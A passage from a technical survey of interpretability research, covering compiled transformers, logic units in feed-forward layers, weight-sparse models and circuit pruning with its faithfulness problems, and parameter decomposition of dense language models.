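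For example, a program might compute the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One layer marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise. An attention head then attends equally to every position up to and including the current one, which averages the marks. For the sequence x, a, c, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr stores the marks and the averages in separate parts of the activations, so there is no superposition unless someone adds it.

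Researchers mainly use compiled networks to test interpretability methods. The compiler determines which head and layer carry out each step, whereas nobody knows the correct task circuit of a trained language model in advance. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used two compiled models to check ACDC, their program for finding task circuits automatically. Lindner and colleagues also compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions, which let them study superposition in networks whose features they already knew.

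Doing well on such a test is necessary, but it isn't very strong evidence, because compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. To reduce this gap, *InterpBench* (2024) uses interchange interventions to train transformers to follow a known circuit, so that their weights look more like those of ordinary models. Even then, the intended program may not be the only valid reading, as the small XOR networks showed.

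### Logic units in a language model

Most of these designs work on small tasks with named inputs. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, put logical units into a language model with 125 million parameters. A transformer's feed-forward layers, unlike its attention heads, process each token separately. Oskin gave a quarter of each feed-forward layer's parameter budget to units that compute two values, A and B, between 0 and 1, and output

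A × B (A and B) and A × (1 − B) (A and not B)

The rest of the layer used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Oskin compared the model with an ordinary one of the same size after one and two passes through the training text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| | Ordinary, one pass | Logical units, one pass | Ordinary, two passes | Logical units, two passes |
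|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.00 | 19.11 | 18.32 | 18.36 |
| Score on a grammar test | 80.7% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 79.0% |

The logical units barely worsened the model's predictions, but the gap in grammar grew. Having a unit that can express NOT did not make the model better at grammatical negation. Some of the weakest results were on words such as "ever" that need a negation or something similar nearby.

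Nor did having units of the form "A and B" make the model use them as logic. If B is always 0.5, both outputs equal A/2, and the unit works like an ordinary one with a single input. Oskin found this pattern in most of the network:

| Layer | Average A | Average B | Average A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.286 | 0.484 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.504 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.030 | 0.506 | 0.014 |
| 11 (last) | 0.067 | 0.506 | 0.034 |

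Oskin concludes that only the first layer made real use of both values, although the logical units supplied 30–47% of the feed-forward output in every layer. The averages alone are weak evidence, because a B that was true half the time and false the other half would also average 0.5. A better test is whether B changes from token to token, which Oskin checked in later versions of the model that had additional units. In 43–49% of their logical units, one of the values hardly varied, while in 51–55% both varied and carried different information.

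The additional units detect whether something occurred earlier in the text and learn how quickly to forget it. Most forget within a few tokens. Some respond to a comparative such as "bigger" and help predict the word "than" shortly afterwards. With these units, the model's logical structure spread to deeper layers, and its grammar score recovered after the first pass. But the readable units made up only a few percent of the network. When Oskin made a feed-forward layer entirely logical, training broke down within about 16,000 steps, out of more than 270,000 in a full pass.

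Oskin's explanation is that a network keeps as much logic as is useful for its task. In small networks trained to report whether an odd number of inputs are true, a single layer of logical units could handle eight inputs, while a layer of GELU units could handle six. Predicting the next word rarely requires this kind of logic, so many of the logical units became ordinary ones during training.

### Unnamed inputs and very large circuits

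Much of the success of these designs has been on tables of data, where each column already has a name. If a gate's inputs are "age over 50" and "smoker", anyone can read it. In Oskin's model, A and B are each computed from 768 activations, most of which mix several features. The design guarantees that a unit combines A and B with AND, but a reader still has to find out what A and B represent. Oskin could do so for only a small share of the units.

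Size is the other obstacle. In 2024, Petersen and colleagues reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a network of 61 million gates. Reading one gate per second without a break would take almost two years. Substituting each gate's formula into the next doesn't help much, because the formula for a two-input gate ten layers up can contain 1,024 inputs.

Some circuits are large only because of the gates they are built from. A chain of 19 XOR gates can compute whether an odd number of 20 inputs are true, and a person could recognize the chain quickly. Checking whether at least 10 of the 20 are true takes dozens of two-input gates, although a single threshold unit can do it. Each of those gates would be readable, but the reader would still have to work out that together they count the true inputs.

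## Does forcing most weights to zero make a language model readable?

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron has a nonzero weight for almost every value it receives, so tracing a signal back through a few layers involves most of the network. Gao and colleagues removed nearly all of these connections during training, leaving only a few to trace from each neuron. They did not build in any logic gates, so the model could learn any computation that its remaining connections allowed.

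### Keeping most weights at zero

The models are similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and learned to predict Python code that other OpenAI models had written. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. Each place in the list is called a channel, and most of the models have 2,048 channels. In a dense model (one with few or no zero weights), each neuron reads from and writes to all the channels.

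Each step of training has two parts:

1. The usual update shifts every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps a fixed share of the weights, those furthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.80, 0, −0.03 and 0, and may keep only two nonzero. If an update changes them to 0.79, 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01, the program keeps the first two, which are the largest in magnitude, and sets the other two to zero. A connection that was zero can therefore come back if a single update makes it stronger than one of the connections that had been kept.

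Training starts with all the weights and gradually forces more of them to zero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Training also keeps at most a quarter of the activations nonzero at many points in the network. With so few connections, a neuron cannot easily spread a concept over many channels, which should reduce superposition.

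One component stays dense, a table with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. It adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token. The table has more than four million entries, but their meaning is simple, and they mean the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow which.

### Finding a task circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it must decide whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the code continues with `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string.

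They then look for the smallest task circuit that can do the job. Its nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. One neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. The search, called pruning, works as follows:

1. Give every node a number between −1 and 1, and keep the node if its number is positive. The same choice applies to every prompt and every token.
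2. Freeze all the other nodes at their average activations (mean ablation).
3. Adjust the numbers to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept.
4. Choose the final number of nodes so that the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. The third step is a yes-or-no choice, which has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

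A frozen node carries no information about the prompt but still adds a constant, much like an extra bias. The researchers also rescale and shift the circuit's final scores to fit the task, and say it is unclear whether this is principled.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. In the prompts for this task, the string follows a bracket, so the opening token is either `("` or `('`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in four steps:

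1. The embedding marks the two kinds of opening token in separate residual channels.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer combine these channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds. The other is a quote classifier, which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. A later attention head finds the opening token and copies its type to the end of the text.
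4. The model predicts the matching closing mark.

In the third step, an attention head multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each token so far. It converts the results into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' values. Here the detector supplies the keys, the classifier supplies the values, and the query from the last token is always positive. The table shows an example with made-up numbers, including a query of 6, for the opening token and four others.

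| Token | Key | Query × key | Share of attention | Value, double mark | Value, single mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening token | 1 | 6 | 99% | 1 | −1 |
| Each other token | 0 | 0 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 |

The head's output is 0.99 for a double mark and −0.99 for a single one, so its sign gives the answer.

The detector behaves like an OR gate. The rest of the circuit is less like Boolean logic because the classifier has three meaningful values (double, single and neither) and the attention head computes a weighted average. In this simplified version, an earlier string of the other kind would get the same attention and cancel the signal. Gao and colleagues claim the mechanism only for prompts like those in their task.

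In ablation tests, the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task. Fixing the query at one value across all the training text raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero, so the query is nearly but not completely constant.

The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its main parts to the rest of the model, and the other 32 presumably serve other purposes. Even so, the researchers are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit by following edges, without any examples of the task.

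They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand, even though they had picked all three tasks because the tasks looked simple. The circuit that tracks a variable's type has 100 edges to the rest of the model. The one that judges how deeply a list is nested has 283, plus 1,217 for parts they left out of the description. This second circuit uses averaging, which makes the model fail on long lists. The averaging also let the researchers trick the model into closing a flat list as if it were nested, by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment.

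### Smaller circuits, weaker models

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

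Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for multiplying blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. They hope instead to make readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look in them for patterns that also occur in larger models.

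The researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has. Readable circuits in larger models are far off, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes scaling up as a challenge.

A small circuit may still be far from a logic circuit. Gao and colleagues replaced every activation in a circuit with a step function that allows only two values. Many circuits could still do their tasks, although the results were noisy. The replacement was generally easier in models with more nonzero weights, even though their circuits were larger. Perhaps a node in a very small circuit has to carry more information in its exact value. For instance, one node in the list circuit has separate levels for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

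Another approach is to limit activations much more severely and leave the weights dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small story-writing model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer can be active on each token. They asked a language model to describe when a neuron is active, then use that description to classify new examples. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. The neurons are easier to describe, but each keeps all its incoming and outgoing weights, so the connections between them are no easier to read.

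### Bridges to a dense model

Since people will keep using dense models, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which convert activations between the two models in both directions before every attention and feed-forward layer. Training penalized conversion errors and bad predictions from hybrid runs, in which one model starts the computation and the other finishes it.

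The researchers then used edits to the sparse model to change the dense model's output. In a prompt with a double quotation mark, they changed the sparse model's channel for quote type as if the mark were single. They converted this change through a bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they made the line `return True` look like `while True`, which should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

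The researchers call these results preliminary. The results show that a named channel in the sparse model corresponds to something in the dense model that affects its output, but not that the dense model computes that quantity by the same steps. The researchers also chose both channels by hand.

### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits do not fully satisfy causal scrubbing and that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. But they argued that freezing nodes at unusual values should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than it helps, so the test was unlikely to make their models look more readable than they are.

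This argument works best for ablations that nobody has selected. Pruning searches a huge number of combinations for the one that does best, so it can find the rare ones that help. Drori reported that this seems to happen in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026). Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the original result. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On a third, which involved question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four experiments suggested that they were not accurate descriptions of the models.

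One test of pruning used a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the real task, the model must choose "he" or "she" after a sentence opening such as "when mia was at the park". In the nonsense version, the right answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still produced a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes. The real task needed about 10, so the nonsense task was at least harder. But a model has no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the behaviour through the choice of what to delete. Earlier researchers had similarly found that deleting parts of a network with random weights can leave one that does well on vision tasks.

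In the second experiment, pruning removed an attention pattern. When the original model chooses a pronoun, one head attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit kept no queries or keys for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were large on names and close to zero elsewhere. If a name has a value of 7 and the other six tokens have 0, focusing on the name gives 7 and averaging all the tokens gives 1. Both results are positive, so both can favour the same pronoun. A reader of the circuit would wrongly conclude that the original model doesn't attend specifically to the name.

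Third, some nodes changed roles. In one pruned circuit, a node's activation showed whether the first person mentioned in a sentence was male or female, and the circuit used this to choose the pronoun. In the full model, the node's activation on the last token did not depend on that person. Another node recognized questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. One node changed less. It responded positively to male names before pruning and negatively to female names afterward, so it distinguished male from female names in both cases, but a description of one version would be wrong for the other.

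The last experiment tested new prompts. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences where the two people had different genders, so two rules fit the data equally well.

| First name | Second name | Correct word | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: opposite of the second name |
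|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time on sentences like the first two rows and 81% of the time on sentences like the last two, so it must rely mainly on the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of them gave the correct word a probability near zero when both people had the same gender, so they had captured only the second rule. Circuits from two runs that differed only in their random numbers could behave completely differently on these sentences.

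### How normalization helps a small circuit cheat

Drori also identified one way a circuit can do well with very few nodes. Before making a prediction, a transformer divides its activations by their overall size, a step called layer normalization. Deleting nodes makes the activations smaller overall, so this division magnifies the ones that remain.

Suppose the full model's final activations have a size of 10, with a component of 2 towards the correct word. Normalization divides this signal by the size, giving 0.2. If a pruned circuit's activations have a size of 1 and a signal of 0.5, normalization gives 0.5. The circuit pushes more strongly towards the correct word than the full model does, even though its signal was a quarter as large before normalization.

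Drori tried freezing the divisors at their values in the full model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They did better on the same-gender sentences in a model with 3,072 channels but worse in one with 1,024, so freezing the divisors isn't enough by itself.

### What the failures do and do not discredit

Drori says these results show a flaw in the pruning and provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. A model may well contain a simple mechanism that the pruning fails to find.

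Drori also departed from the original work by setting deleted nodes to zero instead of using mean ablation, because this usually gave smaller circuits. One commenter was surprised, having generally seen the opposite. In hindsight, Drori thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. We therefore can't assume that the circuits of Gao and colleagues fail as often as Drori's did. The quotation-mark circuit also has support from checks on the full model, which a search for small circuits doesn't provide.

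Drori's main advice is to stop judging methods only by how small a circuit they find for a given loss, because a misleading circuit can score very well. Researchers would need to choose a measure of faithfulness, change the pruning to satisfy it, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

A commenter who works on splitting up the weights of dense models had also seen searches delete parts that cancel each other out. The commenter recommended either adversarial ablation or deleting random subsets of the unwanted nodes instead of all of them at once. Without limits, the adversary could exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit. One possible limit is to make it use the same deletions for a whole batch of examples.

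### Later tests with stricter methods

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, adapted the pruning to transformers that classify photographs and made three changes to the way circuits are found and compared:

- The circuit has to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, so the search gains nothing by correcting them.
- Normalization divides by the full model's divisor or the circuit's own, whichever is larger. In the example above, the circuit's signal would be 0.5/10 = 0.05 instead of 0.5.
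- Circuits from different models are compared only after trimming them to match their models equally well.

Zhang used this method to test whether removing weights from a finished model makes it more readable, and found that removing 70% or 90% of them did not. On average, the circuit for a class of photograph contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 15.6–15.9% in the sparse versions. The sparse circuits had about three to nine times fewer weights, but only because weights had been removed throughout the model.

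Gao and colleagues measured the 16-fold reduction in edges. A model with fewer connections per node will tend to have circuits with fewer edges, even if a reader has just as many nodes to understand. Drori counted nodes and found that the sparse models' circuits still mostly had fewer, so the advantage is probably not just due to counting edges. But those counts came from the pruning that Drori showed to be unreliable.

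Zhang suggests that a model trained with few connections can organize its computation around them, while the computation in a model that has already been trained developed without that limit. Training the same kind of vision model with sparse weights from the start would test this.

A comparison by Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, is less favourable to sparse training. They trained a sparse model with about 27 million nonzero weights on ordinary web text. Deleting its circuits damaged performance on two tasks but had almost no effect or improved performance on two others, so the circuits for those other two tasks were not necessary for the behaviour they were meant to explain. However, the researchers were testing a rival method, and they chose nodes by estimating the importance of each one separately. Gao and colleagues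 had found that selecting nodes in a similar way gives much larger circuits than learning which ones to keep.

### Explaining weights one at a time

All of these circuits describe a model's behaviour on a chosen task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from single weights instead and asked whether a short description could tell when each one matters, on any text like the model's training data. Their method needs no pruning:

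1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these places to a language model, which writes 100 short Python conditions that might describe them, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".
3. Score each condition by switching the weight back on only where the condition holds, and then only where it does not.

The score uses the model's average loss. Let L₀ be the loss of the normal model and L₁ the loss when the weight is zero everywhere. If the weight is on only where the condition holds, the loss is L₂, and if it is on only where the condition fails, the loss is L₃. Then

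recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L₃ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

and the score is whichever is smaller, recovery or 1 − inverse. For example, suppose that deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If switching it on where the condition holds leaves an increase of only 0.00004, recovery is 0.9. If switching it on everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.00036, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9.

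A condition passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds in no more than half the positions. Without the limit on positions, "always true" would get a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A condition that holds at random in half the positions would score about 0.5.

The researchers sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers of four models. The table shows what percentage passed.

| Model | Same text | One new sample of text | Ten new samples |
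|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model, about 99% zeros | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model, about 98% zeros | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the strictest because a weight's average score has to pass reliably, not just on one lucky sample. An earlier version for a 2026 ICML workshop, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The stricter test lowers all the figures but greatly widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Using a different language model to write the conditions changed the percentages by up to 30 points, but not the order of the four models.

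Weights with a larger effect on the loss were easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation, but they include the weights that are zero. In the Python model, the 15% of nonzero weights with a reliable description are only about 0.15% of all the weights. Knowing that a connection is absent helps a reader, but the other 85% of nonzero weights still lack a reliable description.

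Descriptions of single weights can reveal more than a label for the whole neuron does. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", and some of its weights suppress it on similar words such as "thought" and "believed".

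The conditions only describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of them check a single token, and none depends on context such as whether the text is inside an open string, so they probably miss some weights that have a clear purpose. For example, one weight in the circuit for closing strings stops the model from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. When the conditions could check only the current token, the best score for this weight was −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they could check up to eight tokens back, the score rose to 0.83.

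## Can an ordinary model's weights be split into readable parts?

Training a sparse model from scratch doesn't make the dense models people use any easier to read. Parameter decomposition starts from a trained dense model instead. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Researchers hope that each simpler matrix does one recognizable job, even where each neuron does several.

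### Splitting a small matrix by hand

A weight matrix W turns a list of activations, x, into a new list, Wx. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one and can be written as UVᵀ, where U and V are lists of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in U times the j-th number in V. A rank-one matrix multiplies each activation by the matching number in V, adds up the results, and outputs U times the sum. V therefore determines what the matrix reads, and U determines what it writes.

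Suppose a network represents a cat as the activations (1, 1) and a car as (1, −1), so neither neuron stands for one of them alone. The next weight matrix has the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). Nobody could guess its purpose from those four numbers, but it is the sum of two rank-one parts:

| | Reads (V) | Writes (U) | Rows of the matrix | Output for a cat | Output for a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat part | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) and (1, 1) | (6, 2) | (0, 0) |
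| Car part | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, −1) and (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, 4) |
| W | | | (4, 2) and (3, −1) | (6, 2) | (2, 4) |

When the input is a cat, we can delete the car part, or halve it, and the output stays the same.

We could also split W into its two columns. Those are rank-one matrices too, and they also add up to W, but a cat then needs both of them, since (4, 3) + (2, −1) = (6, 2). There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix, and the demand for few parts per input is what favours the cat and car parts here. Because of superposition, a real matrix may handle more features than it has rows or columns, so the method allows more parts than either:

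W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

where c runs over the parts.

### Four aims and five loss terms

The version that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It trains the parts together with a second network, which looks at the model's activations and predicts how important each part is for each token. This importance, g, runs from 0 (we can remove the part) to 1 (the part must stay). During training, the program multiplies each part by a mask

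m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can take any strength.

| Aim | What the loss penalizes |
|---|---|
| The parts add up to the original weights | The average squared entry of the leftover, Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ |
| Each input needs few parts | The sum of gᵖ over all the parts, averaged over tokens |
| Any set that contains the needed parts is enough | Changes in the model's predictions under random masks and, as a separate term, under masks chosen by an adversary |
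| Each part is simple | The sum of gᵖ × log₂(1 + F), averaged over tokens, where F is the part's total gᵖ over a batch of text |

The exponent p is a positive number that the researchers choose. The leftover Δ counts as a part with an importance of 0, so the adversary can remove it too.

Without the third aim, a decomposition could meet the other aims with parts that don't reflect how the model works. For example, a matrix that copies two activations unchanged can be split into one part for each activation. The input (1, 1) needs both parts. But we could add a third part with the rows (½, ½) and (½, ½), and let Δ cancel it so that the total is still right. The third part turns (1, 1) into (1, 1) by itself, so the decomposition could mark it as the only part that matters for this input. The output is right when everything else is switched off, but switching one of the copying parts back on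 changes it to (2, 1) or (1, 2). In the extreme case, a decomposition could have one part for every text in the training data, and reproduce the model perfectly on those texts without containing any of its mechanism.

Restricting each part to rank one limits its complexity, but a single part can sometimes still do two unrelated jobs. Suppose each job matters on 100 tokens in a batch, with no overlap between the two sets. The second aim's penalty is the same whether the jobs are merged or separate, because the importances add up to 200 either way. The last penalty, before averaging, is lower for two separate parts (2 × 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332) than for a merged one (200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530). Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs that some of their parts did two jobs, one when the number they read was positive and the other when it was negative.

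### Earlier versions

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each of their parts spanned the whole network, so it contained as many numbers as the network itself. They used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered for an input, kept a fixed number of parts with the highest estimates, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. A further penalty kept the parts close to low rank. They tested this attribution-based method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew, and it recovered the mechanisms with small errors. One network stored features in superposition, and the method found one part for each feature.

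This method could handle little beyond the toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explained in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that it used a great deal of memory and worked only for a narrow range of settings. It also required specifying in advance how many parts an input should need, which nobody would know for a real model. They switched to rank-one parts, replaced the gradient estimates of importance with learned predictions, and tested those predictions by removing random amounts of the supposedly unimportant parts. The new method recovered the mechanisms of the same toy networks and of two harder ones.

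Random removal was too weak a test for language models because it rarely removes the worst combination of parts. When a decomposition was trained only with random removal, an adversary could make the predictions worse than random guesses by removing only parts marked as unimportant. VPD therefore also trains against an adversary.

### How well the parts reproduce a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on general text and split its 24 weight matrices (all except the ones that convert tokens to and from activations) into 38,912 parts. Only about 10,000 of these ended up in use. The model needs an average of 205 parts to process a token, or about 2% of those in use.

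The next table gives the model's loss with different parts switched on. For comparison, it also gives the share of the original training that would have produced each loss.

| Parts switched on, without Δ | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
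| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the needed parts, the model predicts about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. The only similar figure the researchers know of is 10%, for a method that replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4 with combinations of 16 million features. They caution that such percentages may not be comparable between models.

The adversary does more damage the longer it searches. The KL divergence below measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original model's, with 0 meaning no change.

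| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Removing some sets of "unneeded" parts therefore wrecks the model. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but they argue against requiring complete robustness. Suppose 100 parts that the model isn't using in any meaningful sense each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some activation, in equal numbers. Their effects cancel, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones shifts the activation by 0.5. Nobody knows how much robustness is enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

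### Comparison with transcoders

A common alternative is a transcoder, a wider layer that researchers train to imitate a feed-forward layer while keeping few of its own features active. With both methods trained in their usual way, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts or features. This held for all three ways the researchers counted them.

VPD's advantage came partly from being trained on the model's final output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, some did better than VPD, but only under the conditions they had been trained for. One set was trained with the original model's activations as input at every layer. It raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested the same way, but by roughly 3 when each transcoder's input included the errors of earlier ones. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. The transcoders had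 learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which doesn't help explain what the original layer does.

Transcoders also tend to split broad features into narrower ones when allowed more features, but allowing VPD eight times as many parts hardly changed the number it used, which stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

Repeating VPD from a different random start does not give the same parts, though. The researchers matched each part with its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was 0.48 for what the parts write and 0.52 for what they read, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and untrained parts score about 0.13. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, which would be another case of one set of weights supporting several readings.

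### Tracing a pronoun and a bracket

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that would preserve this prediction even when other parts were adversarially removed, and ended up with 150. The two strongest routes through these parts are easy to describe. In one, attention in the last layer carries a signal for "female" from "princess" to "lost". In the other, feed-forward parts detect that "lost" is a verb and make pronouns more likely.

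When they left out the adversary, the search kept only six parts, almost exactly the ones in these two routes. With those six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above the full model's. But when an adversary could set the strength of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to produce "her" but leave out whatever suppresses competing predictions, much like the misleading circuits that Drori found by pruning sparse models. Even the larger set is incomplete, since an adversary could reduce its probability of "her" to 0.443.

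The same procedure for "The prince lost" also gave six parts, but the ones in the gender route were less specific to men. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the prince's six parts, the model predicted "his". They suggest the model may default to male pronouns unless something indicates a woman.

In a second case, the model had to close the angle bracket in "< u , v", and it gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. The search with an adversary kept 158 parts. Removing two feed-forward parts from the full model lowered the probability to 0.046 and made other closing marks more likely, so these parts help specify which kind of bracket to close.

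The two ways of pruning can also be checked against the full model in the bracket case, and only the adversarial test agreed with it. Removing the second layer's selected attention outputs at "v" reduced the probability in the full model to 0.015. In the 158-part graph, the same removal reduced the probability to 0.021 under an adversary, but left it near 1 when every unselected part was off.

### Rewriting a part by hand

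A rank-one part is convenient to edit because it reads one direction and writes another. For the emoticon edit mentioned at the start of this report, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the direction the part reads and replaced the direction it writes with the one that makes the token "o", the shocked face's mouth, more likely.

The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons. The edit is therefore stronger evidence that they understood this part of the model than evidence that manual editing is a competitive way to change models.

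### Decomposing only what matters for a task

A full decomposition takes a lot of compute, and much of it may be irrelevant to the question being studied. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and puts the rest of each weight matrix into a catch-all matrix. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove any amount of the catch-all, so the rank-one parts must reproduce the model's behavior without relying on it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays fully on. Training needs ordinary text as well because parts trained only on a few inputs can behave arbitrarily on others.

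After checks on toy models and on two short prompts, they applied this to CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. It took about 7% of the computing power of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 parts. A model made of only these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but not on other languages, where it was at least 2. Some parts were surprisingly specific, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

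Another test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its token embeddings. Python programmers usually write `import numpy as np` and `import pandas as pd`, and the model had memorized both endings. The decomposition found 248 parts for these two prompts. Removing the parts specific to either ending erased that ending and barely changed the model's predictions on other text.

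Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped what two pairs of parts write and adjusted their strength. The model now completed `import numpy as` with `pd` and `import pandas as` with `np`, including inside longer pieces of code. This is stronger evidence than the erasure, because training had tested removing the parts but not rewiring them. But these were short, memorized phrases, and the researchers expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit. If a model has two mechanisms for the same task, the catch-all could also hide one of them.

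### Tying parts to features in larger models

Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, is the largest model to which these studies apply parameter decomposition. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) link each part to one feature of the activations and switch it on only when that feature is active. They also train the parts to reproduce the output of the weight matrix itself, so the training signal does not have to pass through all the later layers.

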